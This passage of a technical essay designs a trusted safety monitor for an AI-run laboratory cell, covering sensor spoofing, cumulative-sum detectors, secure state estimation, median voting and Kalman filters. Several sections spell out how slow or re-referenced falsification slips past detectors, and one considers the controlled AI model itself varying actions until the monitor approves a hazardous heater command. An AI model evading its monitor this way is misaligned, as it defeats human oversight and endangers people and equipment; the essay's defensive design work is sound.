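Independent sensors cost money, and Emerson, which makes industrial control systems, says that control and protection share sensors and valves in many existing process plants. Sharing saves on installation and wiring, simplifies the pipework, and sometimes reduces the escape of vapour from fittings. The last point also applies to the cell, because a float switch may need a hole in the vessel, whereas a weighing cell doesn't touch the liquid. But the 61508 Association notes that separating control and protection reduces the analysis needed to show that both are properly designed and managed.

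Upkeep can be a bigger problem than the purchase price. Before the Texas City restart, operators had reported that the level transmitter and the sight glass needed repair. Supervisors postponed repairing the transmitter because they thought there was too little time, and one told technicians to stop checking the alarms for the same reason. A neglected sensor can be worse than no sensor if people still trust it, as the operator trusted the silent switch.

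Even a sensor that is rarely wrong can cause frequent false alarms. If the cell handles 200 commands a day and the sensor wrongly blocks one in 200, work stops needlessly about once a day. If a real hazard arises once in 250 working days, about 250 of every 251 alarms are false, and staff will probably look for ways to bypass them.

Adding a second sensor roughly doubles the needless stops if either sensor can block a command. Blocking a command only when both sensors detect a hazard would remove most of the false alarms, but the protection would fail whenever either sensor failed, on almost 2% of demands instead of 0.06%. Waiting briefly before reacting is often better. If somebody leans on the vessel for two seconds, a monitor that waits three seconds before stopping the pump avoids a false alarm, and the wait lets in only 0.1 litre more.

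An alarm can also lose its value if it goes off too often, even when it is correct. In the 19 restarts at Texas City, the tower's level rose above the high alarm setting 65 times, for more than 50 hours in total. On the day of the accident, this alarm was on throughout the restart, as the operators expected. An alarm should therefore be set at a level that normal work doesn't reach.

The Berlinguette Lab, a materials and chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, gave up its safety sensors. When Wattoo and colleagues visited to see whether RABIT would suit the lab, staff said the reasons were malfunctions and the possibility of frequent false alarms. The paper doesn't identify the sensors or give an alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether better sensors or settings would have solved the problem.

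The staff still worried about the safety of people and expensive equipment, and they stressed that they needed more protection. RABIT can check their equipment commands, but it doesn't account for people nearby. Wattoo and colleagues suggest adding sensors that detect when a robot arm is approaching an occupied area.

### Checking a robot by its sound

Some independent sensors need no changes to the machine. *WaveVerif* (Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) used a phone's microphone to check whether a robot arm had moved as commanded. The microphone shares no wiring, power or software with the arm, so it could still detect a wrong movement if someone had tampered with the arm's software.

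They placed the phone between 30 centimetres and 1 metre from a small desktop arm and recorded seven kinds of movement, along each of three axes and every combination of them. They cut the recordings into one-second clips and extracted features such as loudness and the spread of frequencies. They trained four machine-learning classifiers to identify the movement from these features.

In the baseline test, with slow movements of 1 millimetre, the classifiers were right 80% to 85% of the time. They recognised at least 95% of movements along either horizontal axis alone, but only 54% to 74% of those that combined one horizontal axis with the vertical one. On whole tasks, such as packing or picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, they were right 74% to 86% of the time. Filtering out background noise didn't improve the baseline results.

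These results are too weak for a monitor that stops the robot at every mismatch. If the monitor judged each movement from one clip with 85% accuracy, and the errors were independent, a correct routine of 20 movements would finish without a false alarm only about 4% of the time. With the 99% accuracy that most of the classifiers achieved for one horizontal axis, it would do so 82% of the time. Combining several clips of the same movement might improve accuracy.

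The experiment used only one robot, and a model trained on its sounds may not work for another. It tested whether the classifiers could tell normal movements apart, not whether they could detect a jammed joint or an empty gripper. Erdogan and colleagues suggest using sound alongside other sensors. In a laboratory, a mismatch could prompt the monitor to check a camera or a position switch before the next command, without stopping the experiment.

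## Guarding against deliberately false sensor readings

The precautions against common-cause failure are designed for sensors that fail by accident. Someone who wants a particular command approved can falsify two well-separated sensors at the same time, or shift one reading just enough to change the monitor's decision.

### Who could falsify a reading

Spoofing takes three general forms. An attacker can change the physical conditions at a sensor so that it correctly measures something misleading, alter the signal on its way to the monitor, or replay genuine readings from an earlier time. A private cable makes altering and replaying harder, as do digital signatures and message counters on a shared network. None of these defenses helps when an attacker changes the physical conditions, because the sensor itself sends the misleading reading.

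A false reading alone rarely shows whether someone caused it deliberately. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI systems that act physically, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure as a hostile laser pulse. The monitor's first response should therefore be the same in both cases.

An outsider needs access to the room, the cable or the network to falsify a reading, and ordinary security measures can restrict all three. The controlled system is harder to guard against because its permitted actions may affect what a sensor measures. Suppose the cell gains a robot arm that can reach the vessel. Any force from the arm on the vessel changes the reading of the scale underneath, even though the amount of liquid stays the same. The AI model could cause a false reading without intending to. If it keeps varying its actions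 until the monitor approves the heater, it may find one that raises the reading.

For each sensor, the designer can list the commands that could change its reading without changing the hazard. The monitor sees every command, so it can keep the arm away from the vessel or mark the weight as unknown while the arm is within reach. The model should also have no write access to calibration settings.

Research on spoofing mostly assumes an honest controller. For example, *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) lets the attacker alter any sensor but not the control commands or the defence's code. But an AI model that runs the equipment chooses the commands, so it can time them and predict the monitor's expected readings, although it can't rewrite the monitor's log.

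### Comparing readings with the log

The basic check uses the *residual*, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value the reconstruction predicts. If the log implies 6 litres and the scale shows 3, the residual is −3 litres, and almost any test will raise an alarm. Small residuals are harder to judge because every sensor has some noise.

A single-sample test raises an alarm when one residual exceeds a threshold. A cumulative sum also counts smaller residuals if they persist. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), give the usual formula, which in slightly different notation is

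S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − g)

where S starts at zero, r(k) is the residual and g is an allowance for noise. The allowance has to be larger than the average size of a normal residual, so that the sum keeps falling back to zero when nothing is wrong. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold.

Suppose the vessel holds 3.5 litres, with the pump off and the drain closed. Each minute the monitor takes the previous reading, adds any change that the log implies, and compares the result with the new reading. The single-sample threshold is 0.3 litres. The cumulative test uses an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5. Somebody now falsifies the scale so that its reading rises by 0.2 litres a minute:

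| Minute | Reading (litres) | Residual | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.6, alarm |

The single-sample test never raises an alarm, because no residual reaches 0.3. By minute 8 the reading would be 5.1 litres, enough for the monitor to approve turning on the heater while its element is uncovered. The cumulative test stops this two minutes earlier.

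Urbina and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage of the plant adds hydrochloric acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. A pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. The researchers predicted the pH from the commands to the acid pump and set each test to a false-alarm probability of 1%. Both tests detected the attack when the pH sensor falsely reported a high value, which kept the pump running. Only the cumulative test detected the attack when the pump kept running after an "off" command but reported that it was off.

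They also found that most earlier research had used single-sample tests, although cumulative tests limited the damage from hidden attacks better at the same rate of false alarms. Damage is a more useful measure than the share of attacks detected, because an attacker who knows the test will avoid triggering it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, a poster on the same work, plots the largest undetected deviation against the time between false alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes a similar measure, the set of states a hidden attack can push the machine into.

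### Falsification within the error bound

The cumulative test can also miss a false reading that rises slowly. If the reading rises by only 0.1 litres a minute, the allowance cancels each residual and the sum stays at zero, but the reading still reaches 5 litres after 15 minutes.

The first comparison is weak because it predicts each reading from the previous one, which is already false. The monitor removes this weakness by also comparing each reading with the level calculated from the last verified measurement. In the idle vessel, the error in the calculated level grows by at most 0.05 litres a minute. If the scale is accurate to 0.1 litres, a reading t minutes after verification should be within 0.05t + 0.1 litres of the calculated level. After three minutes, the false reading is 0.3 litres too high, which exceeds the limit of 0.25 litres, so the monitor detects it.

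A falsification of 0.05 litres a minute or less also passes this test, because the monitor can't distinguish it from the leak that its error bound allows for. But the bound also limits the harm, since after 20 minutes an accepted reading can be at most 1.1 litres from the calculated level. If the real level has drifted a full litre the other way, the reading is wrong by 2.1 litres. In general, an accepted reading can be wrong by up to twice the error bound plus the sensor's own error, provided no disturbance exceeds the one the designer assumed.

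Re-referencing can destroy this protection. If the monitor resets its record to the scale's reading every 20 minutes and restarts the error bound from zero, an attacker can add another 1.1 litres of error at each reset. The first reset can move the record from 3.5 to 4.6 litres, and the second can move it to 5.7. The monitor will then approve the heater while the vessel holds only 3.5 litres. The monitor should therefore reset its record to a sensor's value only when a second source agrees. In this case, the float switch just above the heating element would have contradicted the scale at the second reset.

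A small falsification matters most when it changes a decision. Adding 0.2 litres to the reading is harmless at 10 litres but can leave the heating element uncovered at 4.9. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies this idea to robot teams that divide tasks according to their reported positions. An attacker who knows about the monitor may shrink the false signal until it looks normal and still influence which robot gets which task. The method therefore accounts for how a robot's reports affect the allocation as well as how plausible they look. In the cell, a monitor could request a second measurement whenever the scale reads within a litre of a limit.

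### How many false sensors a monitor can correct

Detecting that a reading is false is easier than finding the true value. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved exactly when a monitor can recover the true state of a linear system. A state is *observable* if a monitor can calculate it from the sensor readings, taken at several moments if necessary. With up to s false sensors, a monitor can always recover the true state if and only if the state remains observable no matter which 2s sensors are removed. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) calls this condition 2s-sparse observability.

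The factor of two comes from a short argument:

1. Suppose that, after the removal of some 2s sensors, the remaining ones can't distinguish state A from state B.
2. Divide the removed sensors into two groups of s. Let the first group report what it would in state A, and the second what it would in state B.
3. Either the machine is in state A and the second group is false, or it is in state B and the first group is false. Both explanations need only s false sensors, so no calculation can decide between them.
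4. If A and B always differ in more than 2s sensors, this can't happen. At most s of those sensors are false, which leaves more than s honest ones that contradict the wrong state.

For a single quantity that every sensor measures directly, the condition reduces to counting:

| Sensors measuring the level | False sensors the monitor can detect | False sensors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
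| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

If two scales show 3 and 6 litres, one must be wrong, but it takes a third scale to tell which. The theorem assumes readings without noise, but choosing the middle of three readings works with noise too. If only one scale is false, the middle reading always equals one of the two honest readings or lies between them, however far off the false one is.

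The designer has to apply the condition to each quantity separately, counting only the sensors that help measure it. A scale, a thermometer and a door switch are three sensors, but the door switch doesn't help measure the level. Fawzi and colleagues note that this check is slow for large systems, because it may require a calculation for every subset of the sensors. Five sensors have only 32 subsets, so the check is quick for the cell.

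Two later papers found the same limit under broader conditions. According to *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015), the limit stays the same if the attacker switches from one set of sensors to another during the attack. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) covers a wider class of machines and also requires that fewer than half of the sensors be false. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) illustrates the limit with simulated drones that work out their positions together. After correction, the position error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the drones sent false data and 2.27 metres when half did.

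### The log as a third vote

The cell's two sensors relevant to the heater rule are the scale and the lower float switch. According to the table above, they can reveal one false reading but can't correct it. The command log appears to provide a third source without another sensor.

The command log doesn't automatically count as an extra sensor. The theorem assumes that the monitor knows every command, so having the log doesn't raise the number of false sensors the monitor can correct. For example, if someone makes the scale read 2 litres too high from the beginning, a 3-minute feed still raises the reading by 6 litres, which matches the log. A verified starting level would provide the extra information. Fawzi and colleagues mention that prior knowledge of the starting state could narrow the possibilities, but they don't pursue it.

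In the earlier example, a vessel was verified empty at noon and then fed for 3 minutes. The reconstructed level at 12:03 is 6 litres, give or take 0.27. Suppose the float switch shows that liquid covers the element, but the scale reads 3 litres. The log and the switch agree, so the scale reading is probably the false one.

By 12:50 the log can no longer show which sensor is wrong. Its error bound has grown to 2.62 litres, so the level could be anywhere from 3.38 to 8.62 litres. If the scale now reads 4.6 litres and the switch still shows liquid above the 5-litre mark, the log is compatible with both. If two sensors each report a level, the log can't be compatible with both when their readings differ by more than twice the sum of the error bound and the sensor error. The log's vote is therefore useful only when the last verified measurement is recent or the sensors disagree by a large amount.

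The log must also match what happened. If the hose has a kink and the float switch has stuck, the scale's reading of 3 litres is correct, but the other two sources outvote it. Commands that bypass the monitor are another danger. Fawzi and colleagues describe an attack in Queensland, Australia, in January 2000, in which somebody broke into the controllers of sewage valves and flooded a hotel's grounds, a park and a river with a million litres of sewage. A log of approved commands would not have recorded those valve movements.

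An attacker can drain the vessel by hand and replay old readings from the scale. The log and the scale then agree on 6 litres, while the float switch correctly shows that the element is uncovered. The vote favours the two wrong sources because, by the theorem, a majority of three can correct only one false source. It is safer to use the log's vote to decide which sensor to inspect, and to keep the heater off until somebody has inspected it.

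Checking readings against the log exposes some false readings more reliably than others. A kink, a jam or a lost command can only reduce what the pump delivers, so a reading of 3 litres after a 3-minute feed has several innocent explanations. A reading of 9 litres has very few, because the pump can't deliver that much and somebody would have had to add liquid by another route. This helps with the heater rule, where falsely high readings are the dangerous ones.

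### Falling back on the calculated state

Once a monitor flags a sensor as untrustworthy, it can replace the sensor's reading with a calculated value. Most experiments on this use drones and ground robots, which can't simply stop using their sensors mid-journey.

Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, gave each physical sensor a "software sensor", a prediction from a model of the vehicle that replaces the real sensor's reading during an attack. Errors in the model limit this approach. *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (2020) calculates recovery commands from a simplified model and guarantees recovery only while the difference between the model and the machine stays within a stated bound.

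*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) presents DeLorean, a system that uses command-log reconstruction only for the quantities the monitor can no longer measure. DeLorean stores recent states that raised no alarm. After an alarm, it looks for quantities whose errors have grown over several time steps and traces them to particular sensors. It then calculates the affected quantities from the stored states, the later commands and a model, and continues to use live readings for everything else.

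Dash and colleagues tested DeLorean on four real and two simulated vehicles, adding false values to the readings in software. In the simulated vehicles, they compared it with software sensors and with an earlier method that ignores all the sensors after an alarm. A mission counted as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination:

| Sensor types attacked, of 5 | Software sensors | Ignore all sensors | DeLorean |
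|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

When all five sensor types are under attack, DeLorean has no unaffected sensor left and does no better than the method that ignores them all. On the four real vehicles, it succeeded in every mission when up to three types were attacked and in 80% of missions when all five were.

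Flights of a real drone show how the error grows without live readings. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres. An attack on two of its five sensor types began 5 seconds into the flight and ended at 30 seconds. A recovery method that ignored all the sensors wrongly calculated that the drone was still too low and took it up to 18 metres. After a second attack, which lasted 30 seconds, the drone landed 15 metres from its target. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its planned path during the first attack, and the drone landed at its destination.

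Slow falsification was harder to handle. The detector flagged a persistent attack on every sensor within 3.3 seconds, but a slow attack on GPS alone could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. Dash and colleagues therefore made each block of stored history 15 to 18.5 seconds long. In one simulated flight, gradually increasing falsification took the drone 3.28 metres off course before the alarm. The false states entered the trusted history, but DeLorean recovered because the error was small.

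The same problem arises in the cell. The cumulative test in the example above took six minutes to raise an alarm, so the five readings before the alarm were already false. If the monitor then switches to reconstruction, it should start from the last independently verified level, not from the last reading that passed the test.

Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) used a stricter test for their system, SpecGuard. The vehicle had to end within 5 metres of its destination, and the simulated settings included obstacles. Missions lasted 1 to 5 minutes, with attacks on one sensor at a time. SpecGuard combines DeLorean's calculated states with a neural network trained to steer within rules such as a minimum altitude.

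In simulation, SpecGuard recovered from 92.1% of open attacks and 90.4% of slow ones. DeLorean recovered from only about 46% and 43%, and software sensors recovered from 35% of the slow attacks. DeLorean's earlier perfect score against single-sensor attacks therefore depended heavily on the test conditions. On real vehicles, SpecGuard succeeded in 90% of a drone's missions and all of a ground rover's, but each vehicle made only 20 trips.

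A neural network is a poor fit for a small trusted layer, and the cell's monitor doesn't need one. A drone has to keep flying after its GPS becomes unreliable, but the cell can switch off the feed and the heater. The monitor then only has to determine whether it is safe to restart.

### What the 2026 experiments add

Andersson and Dán tested how long a machine can run on predictions alone. They simulated a pole balanced on a moving cart, with a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor, in 10-second runs. Some of the older methods kept the pole up during a half-second attack. In every longer scenario, including 4-second attacks on multiple sensors, all the older methods failed in all 50 runs. One of these methods ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on the model, and it failed even though the researchers signaled when the attack had ended.

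Their own method calculates the probability that each sensor is false and drops only the suspect ones. It failed much less often. However, a balanced pole is unstable, so errors grow exponentially. A monitor can rely on reconstruction for far longer in the idle vessel, where the error grows slowly and steadily.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* shows how an independent position reference limits error over a longer period. In simulated flights of 400 seconds, the false GPS position moved by up to a centimetre a second. Some drones had an independent absolute position reference, and the others measured their distances to those drones. However fast the false position moved, the corrected positions were wrong by about 0.45 metres for the drones with a reference and 0.56 metres for the rest. Positions reconstructed from commands would have drifted throughout. Early in an attack, though,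 the false GPS position was more accurate than the corrected one, because it had not yet moved half a metre.

Andersson and Dán also used commands to find out which sensor was giving false readings. When their method could not tell whether a sensor's readings were false, it chose a command for which the predicted readings would differ clearly between the two cases. After one attack ended, the method cleared the wheel encoder sooner with these test commands than without them.

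Their equations show that this works only if the command's effect depends on the quantity in doubt. Suppose the scale reads 8 litres but the vessel may hold only 6. Heating can test this, because less water warms faster. One minute at 2 kilowatts would warm 8 litres by 3.6 °C and 6 litres by 4.8 °C if the vessel loses no heat, and a thermometer can detect the difference if its readings haven't been falsified. A short feed wouldn't help, because it adds the same amount of liquid in both cases.

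A short feed can still expose a replay. If someone replaces the current readings with old ones from an idle period, the readings stay flat while the pump adds 2 litres a minute. This check works less well against somebody who knows the commands, because they can calculate the expected rise and supply readings that match.

Andersson and Dán allow a test command only if the machine would stay safe under both explanations. In the cell, this rules out the heating test whenever the vessel might hold only 4 litres, which would leave the element uncovered. So the test is unavailable when it is most needed to apply the heater rule, and the monitor has to use the float switch or call a technician. A monitor that can only approve or refuse commands can't send test commands, but it can check how quickly the water warms whenever the model runs the heater.

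## Combining commands and sensors with little trusted code

A monitor with both a command log and a scale has two figures for the level, and it needs a rule that turns them into one verdict. The rule joins the trusted layer, so a more accurate rule can be a bad choice if nobody can show that it works. Six common rules, roughly in order of complexity, are:

| Rule | Stored values | Tuned parameters | Arithmetic | What needs proof |
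|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto switch | None | Height of the switch | None | The pump can't run while the contact is open |
| Comparison with a tolerance | Calculated level | Tolerance | One subtraction and one comparison | Two correct sources never raise an alarm |
| Interval rule | Lowest and highest level for each source | Error bounds; number of false sources to allow for | Additions and comparisons | The result contains the real level |
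| Median voting | None in the simplest form | None in the simplest form | Three comparisons for three sensors | One false sensor can't push the result outside the honest readings |
| Fixed-gain observer | One estimate per quantity | Model of the machine; gain | Multiplication and addition | Errors shrink instead of growing |
| Kalman filter | Estimates, plus the uncertainty of each one and of each pair | Model of the machine; noise figures for the model and the sensors | Matrix multiplication and division | Errors stay bounded, the noise figures fit the machine, and rounding does no damage |

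The last two are forms of sensor fusion, because they merge the log's prediction and the readings into one estimate.

Suppose a technician reads the cell's level as 10 litres, to within 0.3. The monitor approves 2.5 minutes of feed, and the pump then stays off. Ten minutes after the reading, the level calculated from the log is 15 litres. At the drift rates calculated earlier, the error bound has grown from 0.3 to 0.9 litres, so the level should be between 14.1 and 15.9 litres. The scale is accurate to 0.5 litres.

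### A switch that can only refuse

The float switch near the rim opens its contact at, say, 19.5 litres. The pump runs only if the monitor has approved the feed and the contact is closed. These two conditions give four combinations, which a tester can try by hand. That leaves two physical questions, whether the float moves freely and whether a cut cable stops the pump.

The contact has to interrupt the pump's power supply as well as the approval. It is still closed at 15 litres, so if it were checked only at approval, a 3-minute feed would be allowed and would end at 21 litres. When wired into the power supply, the contact stops the pump at 19.5 litres.

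A faulty switch can stop the pump needlessly or fail to stop it, but it can't start the pump. Adding a switch therefore never makes the monitor approve a command it would otherwise have refused. The more complex rules lose this property once they let one source overrule another. However, the monitor can't use the switch to determine whether the next feed will fit.

### From a tolerance to an interval

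The simplest numerical rule raises an alarm when the scale's reading and the calculated level differ by more than a tolerance. Two sources within their error bounds can differ by at most 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 litres. With that tolerance, a scale reading of 16.2 litres passes but 17.0 raises an alarm. The tolerance should grow with the log's error bound, because the two sources should agree to within 0.8 litres just after the technician's reading.

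After the comparison passes, the monitor still needs a level to use, which an interval rule can supply. The reading of 16.2 litres means the level is between 15.7 and 16.7, which overlaps the log's range between 15.7 and 15.9. If both bounds hold, the level must be in that overlap, so the monitor can use 15.9 as the upper limit. That leaves 4.1 litres of room, before any allowance for errors in the next feed.

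But an overlap doesn't prove that both bounds hold. Suppose somebody has poured in a jug of water and the vessel now holds 16.6 litres. The log's range is wrong, yet it still overlaps the scale's. A monitor that used 15.9 would approve another 4.1 litres, bringing the vessel to 20.7. Unless the designer trusts both bounds, the cautious upper limit is the higher one, 16.7. It leaves room for 3.3 litres, which would bring the vessel to 19.9. For the heater rule, the cautious figure is the lower of the two lower limits, 14.1.

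A reading of 17.0 means a level between 16.5 and 17.5 litres, which doesn't overlap the log's range. At least one source must be wrong, so the monitor declares a fault and uses 17.5 as the upper limit. This is safe as long as one of the sources is right. Using a compromise value of 16 litres would not be safe, because the scale may be right.

These are all cases of Marzullo's algorithm, which *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) summarises. Given n intervals of which at most f are false, the algorithm returns the smallest interval containing every point that lies in at least n − f of them. For two intervals, the result is their overlap if neither can be false, and the full span from the lowest endpoint to the highest if one can be.

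A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier is easier to prove correct. It takes the (f + 1)th largest of the lower ends and the (f + 1)th smallest of the upper ends. At most f intervals are false, so at most f lower ends can be above the real level, and the (f + 1)th largest can't be. The same argument works for the upper ends. *Time/Computationally Optimal Network Architecture* (2013) gives the computation for both methods as proportional to n log n, which is trivial for the few sensors in a cell.

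### Median voting

With three sources, one of which may be false, the variant takes the middle of the three lower ends and the middle of the three upper ends, which is median voting applied to the ends of the intervals. Suppose the cell gains an ultrasonic gauge above the liquid, which reads 15.2 litres and is accurate to within 0.6 litres. The three upper ends are then 15.8, 15.9 and 16.7 litres, and the middle one is 15.9. The third source restores the 0.8 litres of room lost to caution, and the limit still holds if any one source is false.

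Taking the median of the readings is even simpler, and a false reading shifts a median much less than it shifts an average. If the scale sticks at zero and the other two readings are 15 and 15.2, the median is 15, while the average is about 10.

Voters become harder to verify once they store values from one cycle to the next. *Generating Property-Directed Potential Invariants By Backward Analysis* (2013) examines a median voter from the avionics company Rockwell Collins that also keeps a running correction for each of its three sensors. To prove that the output stays bounded, the analysis first had to find that the sum of the corrections always stays between −0.9 and 0.9. The software found this bound in under ten seconds, but a median voter without memory doesn't need this step.

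What a voter does when the sensors disagree matters as much as how it votes. The voter in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) takes the midpoint of the two agreeing readings when exactly one pair of sensors agrees, and the mean of all three when they all agree or all disagree. An autopilot needs some figure to keep flying, but when all three sensors disagree, the mean is a poor choice for the cell. If they read 12, 15 and 19.5 litres, the mean is 15.5, but the vessel may be almost full.

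The published formula also gives no output when exactly two of the three pairs of readings agree, as with readings of 15.0, 15.4 and 15.8 and an agreement limit of 0.5. Trying to prove that every possible input has a defined output would expose this gap.

AP, Babu and John (2025) built a voter for avionics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the code from the proved version (*A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*). The voter keeps the last reliable output for a limited time and counts how many cycles in a row each sensor has looked suspect. The designer sets the noise limit, the number of bad cycles after which a fault counts as permanent, and the number of simultaneous faults to allow for.

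They also proved a limit on what any such comparison can detect. Suppose three scales are each accurate to 0.5 litres, two read 15.5 and the third reads 16.5. If the vessel holds 16 litres, all three are working properly. But the scales could give the same readings if the vessel held 15 litres and the third scale were wrong by 1.5 litres, three times its permitted error, so comparing the readings cannot show whether the third scale is faulty.

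### A fixed-gain observer

An observer predicts the level from the log and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading:

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

With a gain K of 0.2, a prediction of 15 litres and a reading of 16.2 litres give an estimate of 15.24 litres. The observer starts its next prediction from that estimate, so it corrects the record slightly at every reading.

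In the worst case, the new error is (1 − K) times the prediction's error bound plus K times the scale's, which here is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 litres. A weighted average of two bounds can't be smaller than the smaller one, so the observer's guarantee is never better than the more accurate source's. The overlap of two intervals, however, can be narrower than either interval. The observer's advantage is that it averages out random noise.

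The formula also hides faults. If the vessel holds 15 litres and the scale sticks at 13, the estimate falls to 14.6, then 14.3, and reaches 13.7 after five readings. The formula raises no alarm, so the monitor needs a separate comparison to detect such faults.

For a single level, the proof that old errors shrink is one line long, because each update multiplies them by 1 − K, which is between 0 and 1. When several quantities affect each other, the range of possible errors is an ellipsoid instead of an interval. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) annotates each line of code with the ellipsoid that must contain the variables before and after it runs. *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) generates many of these annotations automatically, although the authors first calculated some of the ellipsoids by hand.

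Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, show how much work a larger case takes. They verified an estimator that uses motion sensors and two fixed constants to calculate which way is up for a humanoid robot. They first had to build a library for differential equations, including the theorem that solutions exist and are unique, and another for stability. They then proved that from any physically meaningful start, the error settles either at zero or at the value where the estimate points straight down instead of up.

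The original mathematical argument then shows that almost every starting point leads to the right answer, but the machine-checked theorem covers only the first part of the argument. The theorem is also only about the equations, so the program and the sensors' calibration need separate checks.

### A Kalman filter

A Kalman filter uses the same update but recalculates the gain each time from the uncertainty of its two inputs. For the level,

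K = V/(V + R)

where V is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the reading. After the update, the variance falls to (1 − K)V. It grows again with each prediction, by an amount that the designer chooses to represent disturbances.

Suppose the designer treats each error bound as three standard deviations. V is then 0.3² = 0.09 and R is about 0.028, so K is 0.76. The reading of 16.2 gives an estimate of 15.92 litres, and the reading of 17.0 gives 16.53 litres. Three standard deviations equal 0.44 litres in both cases, even though the sources conflict in the second, because the formula for the variance doesn't contain the reading.

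Many filters therefore add a gate, which rejects readings too far from the prediction. A gate at three standard deviations would allow a difference of up to 3 × √(0.09 + 0.028), or about 1.03 litres. It would reject the reading of 16.2, which the interval rule accepts. The filter treats the two errors as independent and random, so they should rarely be large in opposite directions at once. A steady leak breaks this assumption because it can hold the log near the edge of its range for hours.

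This table gives the upper limit that each rule would put on the level:

| Rule | Scale reads 16.2 | Scale reads 17.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval, both sources trusted | 15.9 | No answer, because the ranges don't overlap |
| Interval, one source may be false | 16.7 | 17.5, with a fault declared |
| Voting on interval ends, with the ultrasonic gauge | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Observer with a gain of 0.2 | 16.1 | 16.2 |
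| Kalman filter without a gate | 16.4 | 17.0 |

If the scale reads 17.0 and the vessel holds 17.4 litres, only the cautious interval rule gives a high enough limit. The vote fails because two of its three sources are wrong, which is more than its designer allowed for. The observer and the filter fail with one wrong source.

Verifying a filter's code isn't enough to show that the filter is right. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that a Kalman filter's behaviour depends strongly on its noise figures, so certifying one for aircraft requires mathematical argument and tests as well as a check of the program. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the assumptions behind the filter rarely hold in practice.

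Rounding can also corrupt the stored variances, sometimes making the filter's uncertainty negative, which is meaningless. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends longer update formulas that prevent this. It also recommends tracking how often the gate rejects readings, which can give early warning of timing and calibration problems. For the cell's six variables, a full filter would store 6 estimates and 21 variances and covariances.

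### Proofs when the monitor can't see the true state

A monitor with imperfect sensors gets readings that may differ from the true values. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, proved what a passed check implies for such a monitor. In their method, the designer proves before the machine runs that the controller stays safe for every true value within the sensor's error Δ of the reading. While the machine runs, the monitor checks only whether some pair of possible true values near the last two readings fits the model. If none does, a fallback controller takes over.

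They proved that this keeps the machine safe despite limited sensor error, and gave a similar proof for actuators that don't follow their commands exactly. But comparing only consecutive readings misses slow drift. After n steps, the true value may differ from the model's value by as much as 2Δ(n + 1).

They solve this by carrying the interval forward. At each step the monitor shifts the old interval by the predicted change and keeps only the part that the new reading allows. Suppose the valves of an idle vessel may leak up to 0.05 litres a minute, either into the vessel or out of it. A scale accurate to 0.5 litres reads 10.0 and then rises by a false 0.2 a minute. Each pair of consecutive readings fits the model, because the check allows them to differ by up to 1.05 litres. The carried interval, however, starts with an upper end of 10.5, which a leak into the vessel can raise to only 10.85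 by the seventh minute. The scale then reads 11.4, which implies at least 10.9 litres, so the interval is empty and something must be wrong.

This rule stores two numbers and needs only additions and comparisons. However, the theorems assume that the sensors are never off by more than Δ. An empty interval shows that an assumption has failed, but not which one. A false reading that stays inside the interval can make it too narrow.

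Mitsch and Platzer's software turns a proved model into a formula that the monitor can evaluate. For a water tank with an imperfect sensor, the formula had 100 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. For a robot avoiding collisions, it had 10,980, after simplification timed out at two minutes. A related patent, *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021), states that evaluation time is proportional to the formula's length. Because rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can produce a wrong verdict, the patent uses interval arithmetic. The cell's monitor can store levels as whole tenths of a litre, so its additions and comparisons are exact.

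### Checking agreement instead of fusing

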